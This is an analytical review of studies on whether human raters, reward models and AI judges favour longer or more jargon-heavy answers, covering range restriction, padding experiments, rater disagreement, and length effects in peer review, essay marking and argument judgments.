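Pairs of responses from different models are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), human assessors compared a baseline model with two models trained on curated data. One trained model wrote a longer answer than the baseline on 79% of the 150 prompts, and the other on 89%. The researchers could not rule out that verbosity had helped the trained models, though they suggest that longer answers were partly an intended result of the training. The two trained models' answers averaged 339 and 335 words, so length can hardly explain why assessors judged them differently from each other.

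Two answers from one model can still differ in quality, since the model may cover more on one attempt than on another. The prompt also has to stay the same. In the study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers compared documents that all came from Claude, but the instructions about quality made some twice as long as others.

Padding responses tests length bias most directly, provided that the added text contains no new information. Zheng and colleagues did this in their repeated-list test, but they tested only AI judges.

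Matching answers by length shows how much of a preference remains without a length difference. Short texts can be matched very closely. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) used pairs of single sentences to test whether reward models favour stereotypes. In one check, the researchers replaced a comparison sentence with another of almost exactly the same length (the average mismatch was at most 0.05 words), and the models' preferences kept the same direction. By contrast, Hu and colleagues used length bands 200 words wide for human raters.

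A regression can stand in for matching. The researchers fitted

logit P = β₀ + β₁·(difference in length)

so that β₀ gives the result for two candidates of equal length. On a set of questions about utilitarian judgments, every reward model favoured the longer candidate, with a β₁ of 0.07 to 0.14 per token. Even at 0.07, ten extra tokens would double the odds of winning. But the models' estimated accuracy at equal length was within 0.03 of their ordinary accuracy. A judge can therefore have a steep length slope that barely affects a study's overall result.

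Researchers can also match answers by quality, by taking pairs that one group rated as ties and testing another judge on them. In *PRIMEAPE*, when human annotators saw a tie but AI judges picked a winner, the AI judges chose the longer answer 53.6% of the time in Yoruba and 79.4% in Spanish. These results show how the AI judges differed from the annotators, but not whether the annotators had a length bias, because the annotators' verdicts determined which answers counted as equal.

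### What a narrow range of lengths can hide

A correlation weakens when one of the variables can vary only a little, an effect called range restriction. *Direct Selection*, a textbook chapter on the subject, gives an example with two American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.66 across the whole sample, but only at 0.43 among people who scored above 1,200 on the SAT. The correlation was lower in this group because their SAT scores varied about half as much, not because the tests were less related.

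Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, give a formula for this effect. If r is the correlation over the full range and u is the restricted spread divided by the full spread (both as standard deviations), the restricted correlation is

r' = r·u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Suppose that length correlates with preference at 0.30, and that a study uses answers whose length differences are only 0.3 times as spread out. The correlation falls to (0.30 × 0.3) / √(1 + 0.30² × (0.3² − 1)), or about 0.09, so length accounts for less than 1% of the variation in preference instead of 9%.

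The slope can stay the same while this happens. Let preference y depend on length x through a fixed slope b, plus a remainder with a standard deviation of e. If x has a standard deviation of s, then

r = b·s / √(b²s² + e²)

If we measure y in units that make its full-range standard deviation 1, then b·s = r and e² = 1 − r². Replacing s with u·s gives the formula above and leaves b and e unchanged. The rater values an extra word as much as before, but the study contains fewer large differences in length to show it.

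To see how this affects preference data, imagine raters with a length slope of 0.6 per 100 words, who choose an answer with 100 extra words 65% of the time. Three researchers give them pairs with different spreads of length. The table assumes that the length differences follow a normal distribution around zero and that each researcher collects 500 independent comparisons:

| Standard deviation of length differences | Correlation with choice | Average gap between chosen and rejected answers | Longer answer wins | 95% margin of error for the slope |
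|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0.28 | 28 words | 61% | ±0.2 |
| 30 words | 0.09 | 2.7 words | 54% | ±0.6 |
| 10 words | 0.03 | 0.3 words | 51% | ±1.8 |

The average gap, the statistic Bansal and colleagues reported for their comparisons, shrinks fastest. Cutting the spread to 30% leaves only about a tenth of the gap. A slope estimated from the narrow pairs would still be correct on average, but much less precise. A researcher with a spread of 30 words would need about nine times as many comparisons as one with a spread of 100 to measure the slope equally well.

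The Alpaca pairs probably resemble the middle row, because the 128-token cap rules out the differences of several hundred words found in other datasets. Raters who showed no visible preference for length in the Alpaca pairs could therefore have shown an obvious one if the lengths had differed more.

The range of lengths in a study can also be too wide. *Direct Selection* shows that studying only people at the two extremes makes a correlation look stronger than it is in the whole population. Hu and colleagues created a similar effect by comparing very concise answers with ordinary ones. The longer answers won a large share of comparisons partly because the pairs differed in length more than usual.

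According to Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, the formula holds when y changes linearly with x, with the same scatter at every value of x, and when researchers select cases by x alone. Preference data only partly meet these conditions because a choice between two answers is not a continuous score, so the formula is only an approximation here.

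Selection by length alone is the more doubtful condition. A length cap cuts long answers short, which can make them worse, instead of removing them from the dataset. Using a single model restricts length indirectly, as Hunter and colleagues use the term, because the researcher selects by model and not by length. It also removes the pairs in which a stronger model wrote more. If longer answers are better mainly in those pairs, removing them lowers d, the rate at which quality rises with length, and so lowers the estimated slope b + c·d. A single-model dataset can thus show a smaller length association both because its lengths vary less and because the slope is lower, and the lower slope would remain even with unlimited data.

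### Lawyers' choices before and after a reversal of length

Yang and colleagues used 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection compiled by the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks include drafting counterarguments to a brief and summarising a credit agreement. For each task, Claude wrote 50 documents at each of three quality levels. The prompts differed only in a profile that asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities, including completeness and depth of analysis.

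Asking for more completeness and depth also made the documents longer. The excellent document was typically 1.99 times as long as the intermediate one and 1.38 times as long as the good one. The document with the higher intended quality was the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons, or all but about 11 of the 1,530 pairs. The 51 practising lawyers chose it in 66.9% of comparisons. With so few exceptions, a regression could not have separated the effects of quality and length.

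If lawyers were counting words, larger differences in length might have produced stronger preferences. Yang and colleagues divided the comparisons into four groups to check:

| Difference in length | Higher intended quality chosen |
|---|---|
| 3–337 words | 64.0% |
| 337–595 words | 67.1% |
| 596–961 words | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 words | 65.7% |

Among the lawyers, there was no evidence that the size of the length difference mattered (p = 0.206). But in the Indian-language study by Watts and colleagues, the length preference grew as the difference increased, up to 100 words. Both results can be right if people notice that one text is longer but, beyond a certain point, pay little attention to how much longer it is. Even the smallest quarter of length differences in the legal study runs up to 337 words, so the lawyers' choices are weak evidence about differences of 10 or 20 words.

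Range restriction helps to explain the null result in the Alpaca data only if people respond weakly, or not at all, to small differences in length. It hides a preference that grows with each extra word, but a strong preference for whichever answer is longer, however small the difference, would still show up, and the Alpaca data showed no sign of one.

For the length reversal, the excellent document stayed the same, and the target length for the regenerated weaker one was

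target = 2 × (length of excellent document) − (length of weaker document)

If the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 800, the target was 2,200 words, which kept the 700-word difference but made the weaker document the longer one. The researchers gave Claude the same request for good or intermediate quality as before, plus the word target. They accepted a new document if it was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent one.

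Twelve lawyers returned to judge pairs they had seen before, with the longer version in place of the weaker document. The table shows how often they chose the excellent document:

| Excellent document compared with | Judgments | Original pair | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop was 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1). Each lawyer's new choices were compared with the same lawyer's earlier ones, so differences between lawyers cannot explain the drop.

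### How much of the lawyers' preference went with length?

Yang and colleagues used a simple model to divide the lawyers' preference into two parts. L is the part associated with length, and Q is everything else that favoured the excellent document:

P(excellent chosen, original pair) = 0.5 + Q + L

P(excellent chosen, reversed pair) = 0.5 + Q − L

Subtracting one equation from the other gives L = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 percentage points. Adding them gives Q = (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50 = 7.0 points. If the two documents had been equally long, lawyers would therefore have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time.

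The estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and 0.7 to 13.2 points for Q. Length is associated with an estimated 66% of the original advantage, but the intervals are consistent with about 44% to 94%. The intervals account for differences between the 12 lawyers but not for possible similarity among judgments on the same task, so the true uncertainty could be larger.

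In the model, length has the same weight in both directions and regeneration changes only length. Yang and colleagues warn that the longer documents may contain more useful analysis or differ in quality for other reasons. If regeneration made the weaker documents 10 points more attractive for reasons unrelated to length, the drop of 26.7 points would equal 2L + 10, so L would be only 8.3 points and Q would be 12.0.

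The regenerated documents quite likely contained useful additions. Claude's original instructions were to be concise and avoid filler, and the follow-up added only the word target to the same prompt. To reach three times the original length while following those instructions, Claude would have had to cover more points. Length bias would not be needed to explain the lawyers' choices if the regenerated documents had become about as good as the excellent ones, but nobody independently checked whether they had.

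Yang and colleagues also suggest that lawyers may have saved time by relying on shortcuts such as length, but their figures give this little support. Lawyers chose the higher-quality document, which was almost always the longer one, in 64.9% of quicker evaluations and 70.8% of slower ones. If haste had made lawyers rely on length, they should have chosen the longer document more often in the quicker evaluations. But haste may also have made their choices more random, which could hide such an effect.

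In a separate part of the study, lawyers scored documents one at a time with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that add or subtract points. The higher-quality document scored higher in only 54.2% of pairs, counting each tie as half a win. The higher-quality document was nearly always the longer one, so length gave almost no advantage under the rubrics either.

One reason is that extra text earned no points unless it met a listed criterion. On individual criteria that award points, excellent and intermediate documents scored the same 75.4% of the time. The excellent document scored higher in 14.1% of cases and lower in 10.5%. Lawyers using the rubrics may have been less likely to reward needless length, or they may have been unable to credit good analysis that the rubric writers had not anticipated. The 54.2% fits both explanations, because the longer documents were also meant to be better.

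### People's choices between rewritten answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to testing padding. They studied whether reward models and AI judges overvalue certain features of an answer, including length and jargon, and collected human choices for comparison. They used 100 pairs each for length and jargon, based on one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena.

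GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to be longer, and then rewrote the long version to be shorter. For both rewrites, it was instructed to change only the length. People compared the two rewrites with each other. Because both versions had been rewritten, any side effects of rewriting were less likely to favour one of them. The jargon pairs were made the same way, with technical terms in one version and everyday language in the other.

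Participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online recruitment service, and had passed its assessment for AI tasks. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. They could declare a tie and had to explain their choice.

| Feature | People chose the version with more of it | Reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
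| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

After the researchers removed ties and three-way splits, the human percentages match people choosing the longer version in 30 of 89 pairs and the version with more jargon in 19 of 91. With samples of this size, the true figures could plausibly be 25% to 44% for length and 14% to 30% for jargon. Both ranges are below 50%, so people tended to prefer the shorter and plainer versions.

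Majority voting makes the preference for short answers look stronger than it was in individual choices. If three people each independently pick the longer answer 39% of the time, the majority picks it only about 34% of the time. The reported agreement rate implies that 14 of the 89 verdicts on length were unanimous, compared with 29 of 91 on jargon. Many participants may therefore have had only a slight preference about length, while the dislike of jargon was more consistent.

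The reward models favoured longer answers, while people favoured shorter ones. People also disliked jargon, but the models' choices were, on average, split almost evenly for and against it. These choices conflicted with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra examples in which the rejected answer had been made longer, vaguer or heavier in jargon. The models went from choosing the longer answer 60.1% of the time to 45.2%, and the answer with more jargon from 47.5% to just over 23%. But their disagreement with people about length fell by only 3.6 points. They chose long answers less often without learning much about which ones people disliked.

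The jargon result also suggests that people do not generally take rich vocabulary as a sign of quality, since most were not impressed by phrases such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" in an answer about exercise. This evidence is limited, however, because an answer can replace common words with technical ones without using a wider variety of words. The jargon versions were also written for experts, although the questions gave no sign that an expert was asking.

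In the data used to train the reward models, when only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. In ordinary pairs like these, the answer with jargon may also be more accurate or detailed. When GPT-4o varied the jargon and tried to keep the content fixed, people tended to prefer the answer with less jargon. This is strong evidence that a feature can be associated with winning in ordinary pairs even when people dislike it, although the two datasets had different raters.

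Bharadwaj and colleagues report no such reversal for length, whose correlation with people's choices was about the same in the training data and the rewritten pairs. The way the pairs were built therefore cannot explain every difference between datasets.

### Which experiment says more about length bias?

Greater length made a weaker legal document competitive with an excellent one in one experiment, but made a short answer less popular in the other. The results most likely differ because of what the added words contributed. Claude had to write a new document of a given length and had room to add analysis, whereas GPT-4o was supposed to lengthen an existing answer without changing its content.

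The experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues is therefore the better test of length bias, because that bias is a preference for extra words that do not improve the answer. However, the answers in a pair can differ in more than length. In a sample pair from the paper, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds useful information about jogging, cycling and a daily minimum of 30 minutes, but in a sentence that is much harder to read. People may have rejected some long versions for clumsy wording and accepted others for their extra detail.

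Raters could have a small length bias and still choose the short version if stretching the answer made it clumsy and less clear. The result rules out a length bias strong enough to outweigh this loss of clarity, at least for these questions and raters. It is also hard to reconcile with people rewarding padding as readily as GPT-3.5 rewarded the repeated lists.

The study by Yang and colleagues used expert raters and documents that resembled real work, and each lawyer judged both versions of a pair. It gives good evidence that something about the longer documents changed the lawyers' minds, but its 66% should not serve as an estimate of length bias.

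The experiments suggest that human raters tend to prefer longer answers mainly because those answers contain more useful content rather than padding. This would also fit the Alpaca pairs, where nobody asked the model to make one answer more thorough than the other and the cap left little room for extra detail. If the longer answers' extra coverage roughly offset their repetition or unfinished endings, raters who cared only about content would have shown no preference for length. Raters with a small length bias would also have shown none if the narrow range of lengths concealed it.

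## Do the raters, their instructions and the form of the question explain the differences?

Raters, instructions and the form of the question probably all affect how often the longer answer wins, but the available studies do not show that any of them explains the conflicting findings about human raters. The choice between scoring and comparing cannot explain the original conflict of 2023, because people compared pairs of answers both in HH-RLHF, where the longer one tended to win, and in the Alpaca study, where it did not. Differences between individual raters could matter more, because only 13 people compared the Alpaca pairs and they may not have been typical.

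### What crowd workers and experts notice

Crowd workers paid by the task have a reason to finish quickly, and they often know little about the subject. If they can't tell whether an extra paragraph is correct or repeats an earlier one, they may give the answer credit for looking thorough. Experts are more likely to notice padding, but also useful detail.

Expertise could therefore lower the length slope b and raise c, the weight a rater gives to quality, and these changes can cancel out in the estimated slope. Suppose that quality rises by d = 0.5 points per 100 words. The estimated slope for crowd workers with b = 0.3 and c = 0.3 would be 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45. For experts with b = 0.1 and c = 0.7, it would also be 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45, although their length bias is only a third as large. Expert raters can thus show a strong length association, as the lawyers did, without being more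 biased than other raters.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what crowd workers' scores miss, using 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of workers scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, including repetition, irrelevance and false claims.

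Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while false claims lowered it much less. The workers gave longer texts higher scores until repetition became a problem. However, the texts came from several models and three tasks, so the longer ones may have scored higher because they contained more useful content.

A second experiment tested how well workers spot errors. Language models wrote 1,500 new answers, some in their ordinary style and others with instructions to sound assertive or cautious, or to use simple or complex language. The researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves, as a stand-in for expert judgment. The table shows how often each group found an error in answers that were not refusals:

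| Style of answer | False claims, workers | False claims, researchers | Repetition, workers | Repetition, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 3.2% | 15.2% |

The researchers found repetition in answers written in complex language almost five times as often as the workers did. Raters may therefore miss padding when the wording is elaborate, which would make them seem to like both length and rich vocabulary.

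The gap between the groups is probably smaller than it looks. The 300 checked answers covered five styles, so the 15.2% represents only about nine answers. The workers' figures are also majority verdicts, which leave out errors that only one worker noticed. The researchers looked only for errors, so their results don't show whether experts would have preferred shorter answers.

In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, workers gave higher scores to answers that other workers had rated as more complex (a correlation of 0.53). This seems to contradict the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which people rejected the version with more jargon about four times out of five. The likely reason is that Bharadwaj and colleagues designed their versions to have the same content, while the content also changed in the other experiment. Hosking and colleagues had models write new answers "as if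 you are an expert", and found slightly fewer false claims in these than in the simple ones.

### Paid annotators and website users

People who vote on a public website may not want the same things as recruited annotators. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a neural network to find features, such as jokes or headings, that often differed between the answers in seven preference datasets. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning.

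Some features raised an answer's predicted win rate in one dataset and lowered it in another. Flippant jokes raised it on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Refusing a request lowered the predicted win rate by 31 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, while going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF.

Movva and colleagues held the difference in word count fixed throughout, so these reversals are not evidence that some groups like long answers and others like short ones. Results were more consistent for structured formatting, a feature more closely related to length, which tended to beat plain paragraphs across datasets. The datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so the raters may not explain the reversals.

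### The average slope and its spread

If a preference for length is a general property of people, the average slope should be positive and individual slopes should be close to it. To describe both, we can give each rater i a separate slope:

logit P(rater i chooses A) = bᵢ·(length of A − length of B) + c·(quality of A − quality of B)

The slopes bᵢ have an average of b̄ and a standard deviation of τ. The table shows three groups with the same average, 0.2 per 100 words, assuming that the slopes follow a normal distribution. The last column shows how often the middle 95% of raters would choose an answer that is 100 words longer than an equally good rival:

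| Spread of slopes, τ | Raters who favour length | How often they choose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Nearly all | 53–57% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 45–64% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 31–76% |

Readers of a study that reports only the average could not tell these groups apart. In the first, nearly all raters slightly prefer longer answers. In the last, a third of the raters prefer the shorter answer, some of them strongly. Even an average of zero could result from half the raters preferring longer answers and half preferring shorter ones.

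Movva and colleagues estimated this kind of spread for other features in Community Alignment, a dataset that records which annotator made each choice. Annotators differed most on the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists, which had an average slope of −0.37 and a τ of 0.42. The next largest τ was 0.22. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Annotators' age, gender and education also predicted their preference between the two.

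They report no such spread for length, and their equation uses a single length coefficient for all annotators. The result for paragraphs shows that people can differ widely over how an answer is presented, but their tastes in length may be more alike.

### Disagreements over long answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines disagreements between raters in two datasets, MultiPref and Nvidia's HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and labelled the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair.

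Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement. It played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, or roughly 15% and 11% of all pairs. In one example, someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer goes through a list of factors in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than mistakes. That may be true of length, but it can't be established from the labels, because even raters whose choices depend equally on length will often disagree by chance. To find out whether one rater consistently favours longer answers more than another, a researcher has to compare their choices across many pairs.

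In MultiPref, 189 raters judged an average of 225 pairs each. If the length differences have a standard deviation of 100 words, the 95% margin of error for one rater's length slope would be about ±0.26 per 100 words. That is too wide to draw many conclusions about a single rater, but 189 such estimates would give a useful measure of how much raters differ. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 raters with an average of 75 pairs each, which gives a margin of ±0.45 under the same assumption.

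Researchers do not always estimate separate slopes for each rater, even when studying disagreement. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of why annotators differ, left them out because there was no strong theoretical reason to include them and the computation was infeasible. A study of length alone would need only one slope per rater, which takes much less computation.

### Why 13 workers may be too few

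The spread of slopes also affects how well the Alpaca result generalizes to other people. Even if each worker made an unlimited number of choices, the average slope would vary between groups of n workers, with a standard deviation of τ/√n.

For the 13 workers who compared Alpaca pairs, a τ of 0.5 gives the group's average slope a standard deviation of 0.5/√13 = 0.14. If the average slope among all potential workers is 0.2, a random group of 13 would then have an average of zero or less about 7% of the time. With a τ of 0.2, this would almost never happen. An unrepresentative group is therefore a plausible explanation for the null result only if people differ greatly in their taste for length. Sampling so few workers adds to the uncertainty from the small number of pairs and their narrow range of lengths.

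*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) illustrates how much differences between raters can matter, although it does not concern length. Annotators compared pairs of stories by different language models. When the researchers resampled these pairs, annotators preferred GPT-5's stories to those of the older GPT-4o in at least 99.9% of the resamples. When the researchers also allowed for differences between annotators, the preference was no longer statistically significant.

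### What raters are told about length

Instructions can change both what raters choose and which choices count as biased, and developers have treated length differently in theirs. OpenAI told the raters of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, that being helpful included avoiding overly long or rambling answers. Nvidia had its HelpSteer raters score verbosity separately from helpfulness. The workers in the Alpaca study received neither kind of guidance, but their criteria also left out detail and completeness, and this omission might have weakened a preference for longer answers.

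A separate verbosity score lets a developer examine length directly, but it does not specify how much length should affect the helpfulness score. In HelpSteer2, verbosity still contributed to 44% of the disagreements over overall helpfulness.

Raters may also struggle to judge several criteria separately. Hosking and colleagues tested this by occasionally showing workers an answer to a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less likely to be true, yet workers marked them as factually wrong more often, perhaps because they had already decided that the answers were bad. A rater who dislikes an answer could likewise call it too long for reasons unrelated to its length.

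In the same study, the workers who checked for errors also gave each text an overall score, while other workers gave scores without seeing the list of errors. Almost every type of error was more strongly correlated with the scores of the workers who had seen the list. Since the list included repetition and irrelevant content, asking raters to check for such errors might make them less tolerant of padding.

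Two of the models also changed places in average score. Without the list, Falcon scored 3.79 and MPT 3.76. With it, Falcon scored 3.66 and MPT 3.77, and MPT had fewer errors of most kinds. These differences are small, so chance may explain them.

The correlations may also be stronger because the workers who had seen the list supplied both the error marks and the scores. A person who dislikes a text may mark more errors in it and also give it a low score, which would strengthen the correlations even if the list didn't change anyone's standards. Hosking and colleagues don't say that they assigned workers to the two groups at random, and their discussion of length does not compare the groups. None of the human studies discussed so far randomly chose some raters to be told to penalise needless length and told the others nothing about it.

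Telling judges to ignore length may not remove the bias, at least when the judges are AIs. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) asked AI judges which of two answers better followed a set of formatting rules, and told them not to let length influence the verdict. Both answers followed all the rules, but one used more elaborate language, and the smaller judges often preferred it.

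Datasets collected with identical instructions can also reveal different preferences. Movva and colleagues point out that annotators for both PRISM and Community Alignment were told to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's came from one model that had been asked for diverse values, and they differed more in topic and less in style. Range restriction can therefore hide a preference for style as well as for length.

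### Answers seen alone and side by side

The psychologist Christopher Hsee proposed in 1996 that people weigh features differently when they see two options together (joint evaluation) than when they see only one (separate evaluation). In one of his examples, one music dictionary has 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and another has 10,000 entries and looks new. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, while those who saw only one offered more if it was the undamaged one, because few of them knew whether 10,000 entries was a lot, but a torn cover is easy to recognise.

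Length may be hard to judge without a comparison. A 250-word answer does not seem especially long or short on its own, but it looks thorough beside an 80-word one. If raters take length as a sign of quality, they should favour it more when they see two answers together than when they score each separately. But seeing the answers together can also make padding more obvious, because the rater can see that the longer answer adds nothing. Side-by-side comparison could therefore either strengthen or weaken the preference for length.

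Tripathi and colleagues used answers from MT-bench to test whether four AI judges behaved differently when comparing two answers than when scoring each one separately. They had another model rewrite the answer a judge had originally rejected, then checked whether the judge now preferred it. When the rewrite was "prolix", the judges changed their preference in 35.2% of cases when comparing answers and 9.25% when scoring them separately.

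This seems to support the prediction, but it provides little evidence about length because the rewriting instructions asked for advanced vocabulary, technical terms and intricate sentences, not for more words. Making the answer more assertive or more flattering changed the judges' preferences about equally often (35.5% and 34.9% of comparisons). Some of the changes may therefore have come from the rewriting itself or from inconsistent judging. The researchers report no test with a neutral rewrite, which would have shown how many.

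Scoring can also hide a preference that a direct choice between answers would reveal. Suppose padding raises a judge's impression of an answer by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, but the judge gives only whole-number scores. If the impressions are spread evenly between whole numbers, a padded answer and an equally good original will get the same score 70% of the time. If the judge had to choose between them, it would pick the padded answer every time. Over many answers, the same bias would still raise the average score by 0.3 points.

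Ties were far more common with scores than with comparisons. When two answers followed the formatting rules equally well, the AI judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. Among the human workers in the Alpaca study, the difference was only about 10 percentage points.

For people, it is important to distinguish how many answers a rater sees from whether the rater gives a score or makes a choice. Several of the human studies combined these differently:

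| | One answer at a time | Two answers together |
|---|---|---|
| Rater gives scores | Alpaca ratings; lawyers' rubric scores | Hosking and colleagues; HelpSteer2 |
| Rater picks an answer | Not possible | Alpaca comparisons; MultiPref; lawyers' comparisons |

The lawyers favoured the longer, better document much more clearly when comparing documents than when scoring them separately, which fits Hsee's prediction. But they used a detailed rubric only for the scores, so the criteria changed along with the form of the question. The Alpaca results don't fit the prediction, because neither the comparisons nor the separate scores showed a preference for length, though both tests could have missed a modest one.

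The right-hand column shows that length can matter when people give scores. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, workers saw two texts at a time and gave higher scores to longer texts until the texts became repetitive. HelpSteer2 raters also read both answers before scoring them, and verbosity contributed to their disagreements about as often as it did in MultiPref, where raters picked an answer. Seeing two answers together may therefore matter more than choosing between them, but the two datasets had different raters and pairs of answers.

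## Do people favour longer and more varied text outside AI evaluation?

People often favour longer text outside AI evaluation too, and in one randomised experiment they did so even though the extra words added nothing. But trainee teachers gave longer essays lower marks. There is much less evidence on varied vocabulary, though students who read text with needlessly long words tended to think less of the author.

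### Peer reviews padded to almost three times their length

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested whether padding makes a review of a scientific paper seem better. They took ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, and wrote a longer version of each by hand. They turned the headings of text boxes into opening sentences, copied the summary into other sections, wrote out the multiple-choice ratings in words and pasted in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755.

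The 458 evaluators had reviewed other papers for the conference or supervised their reviewing, and the researchers matched them to papers close to their own work. Each evaluator received one paper with either the original or the padded review, chosen at random, and scored the review from 1 to 7. They also rated it on four criteria, each on a five-point scale. The last column of the table shows how often a randomly drawn score for the padded version beats one for the original, with ties counted as half:

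| What evaluators scored | Average gain from padding | Padded version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (7-point scale) | 0.56 | 64% |
| Covers all required aspects | 0.83 | 71% |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 | 60% |
| Supports its claims | 0.31 | 59% |
| Understands the paper | 0.25 | 57% |

Padding a review raised its score for coverage most, perhaps because a full text box looks like a complete answer. Scores for support also rose, even though copying an abstract into a review doesn't support the reviewer's claims.

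The overall gain from padding is large compared with real differences in quality between reviews. In a separate analysis of thousands of ordinary evaluations, Goldberg and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation of underlying review quality was about 0.76 points. Padding raised scores by roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation.

However, the effect per word is small. A share of 64% means log-odds of 0.58, and the padding averaged 487 words, so the slope is about 0.12 per 100 words. Because the padding added nothing useful, this slope estimates the bias b without the c·d that comes from useful content. If the slope were the same for short chatbot answers, an answer with 50 extra words would win only 51.5% of the time. The Alpaca study could not have detected a preference that weak.

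Different people scored the two versions, so some of the noise comes from some evaluators being stricter than others. This noise would cancel out if the same person scored both. Based on the researchers' estimates of how much evaluators vary, the 64% would then rise to about 67%, provided that seeing both versions did not make the padding easier to spot.

The researchers themselves judged that the padding added nothing, though there is little reason to doubt this because the padding was copied text. A more serious limitation is that the evaluators were volunteers who knew they were in a study, and their scores had no consequences. They might have read more carefully if a prize or a reviewer's reputation had depended on the result.

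### Essay markers who reward length and trainees who don't

Long essays tend to get high marks. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which most studies found a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 between the length of a written response and its score. To find out how much of this reflects ability, the researchers analysed 2,389 English essays by secondary-school students in Germany and Switzerland. The students had 30 minutes to discuss whether a teacher's rapport with students matters more than knowledge of the subject. Trained raters from the company behind the TOEFL language test scored the essays from 0 to 5.

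The students' proficiency in English, together with background variables such as gender and cognitive ability, explained 38% of the variation in scores. Adding word count raised this to 62%. The proficiency measure combined school grades, reading, listening and the students' opinions of their own writing, but did not include an independent test of writing. A student who plans quickly and has more to say could write a longer and better essay without being better at listening comprehension, so differences in essay quality may account for a good deal of the extra 24 percentage points.

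Fleckenstein and colleagues then asked 84 trainee teachers, with no experience of scoring such essays, to rate nine each. The researchers had chosen the essays so that length was unrelated to the trained raters' scores. The trainees preferred the shorter ones:

| Trained raters' score | Short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
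| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |

Most of the difference came from weak essays. The researchers suggest that many language teachers see writing mainly as avoiding mistakes, and a long, weak essay has room for more of them.

The way Fleckenstein and colleagues matched the essays allows another explanation. Suppose the trained raters gave half a point too much for every extra 100 words. If they gave two essays a 3 and one was 100 words longer, the longer one would be half a point worse. Trainees who judged only quality would then give it a lower score, as the trainees in the experiment did. Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but find it implausible that novices would be less biased than experts. Without a measure of quality independent of human raters, we cannot tell from the experiment whether the trained raters overvalue length or the trainees undervalue it.

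### Convincing arguments and satisfying explanations

Length is also a good predictor of which argument people find convincing. In *Which argument is more convincing?*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) collected human judgments on about 16,000 pairs of short arguments from the web. Both arguments in a pair took the same side on a question such as whether to ban plastic water bottles, so a judge's opinion on the question could not favour either argument.

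Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky (2017), in *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge*, used 11,650 of these pairs to test a rule that always picks the longer argument. The rule matched the human choice 77.3% of the time, compared with 78.1% for an earlier program that used many hand-designed features of the text. This is a much stronger association than in most of the chatbot data. But the judges had overwhelmingly explained their choices by saying that an argument had more details, facts or reasons, or went deeper. An extra reason is an improvement when the task is to convince someone, so the judges probably favoured longer arguments much more for their useful content than for padding.

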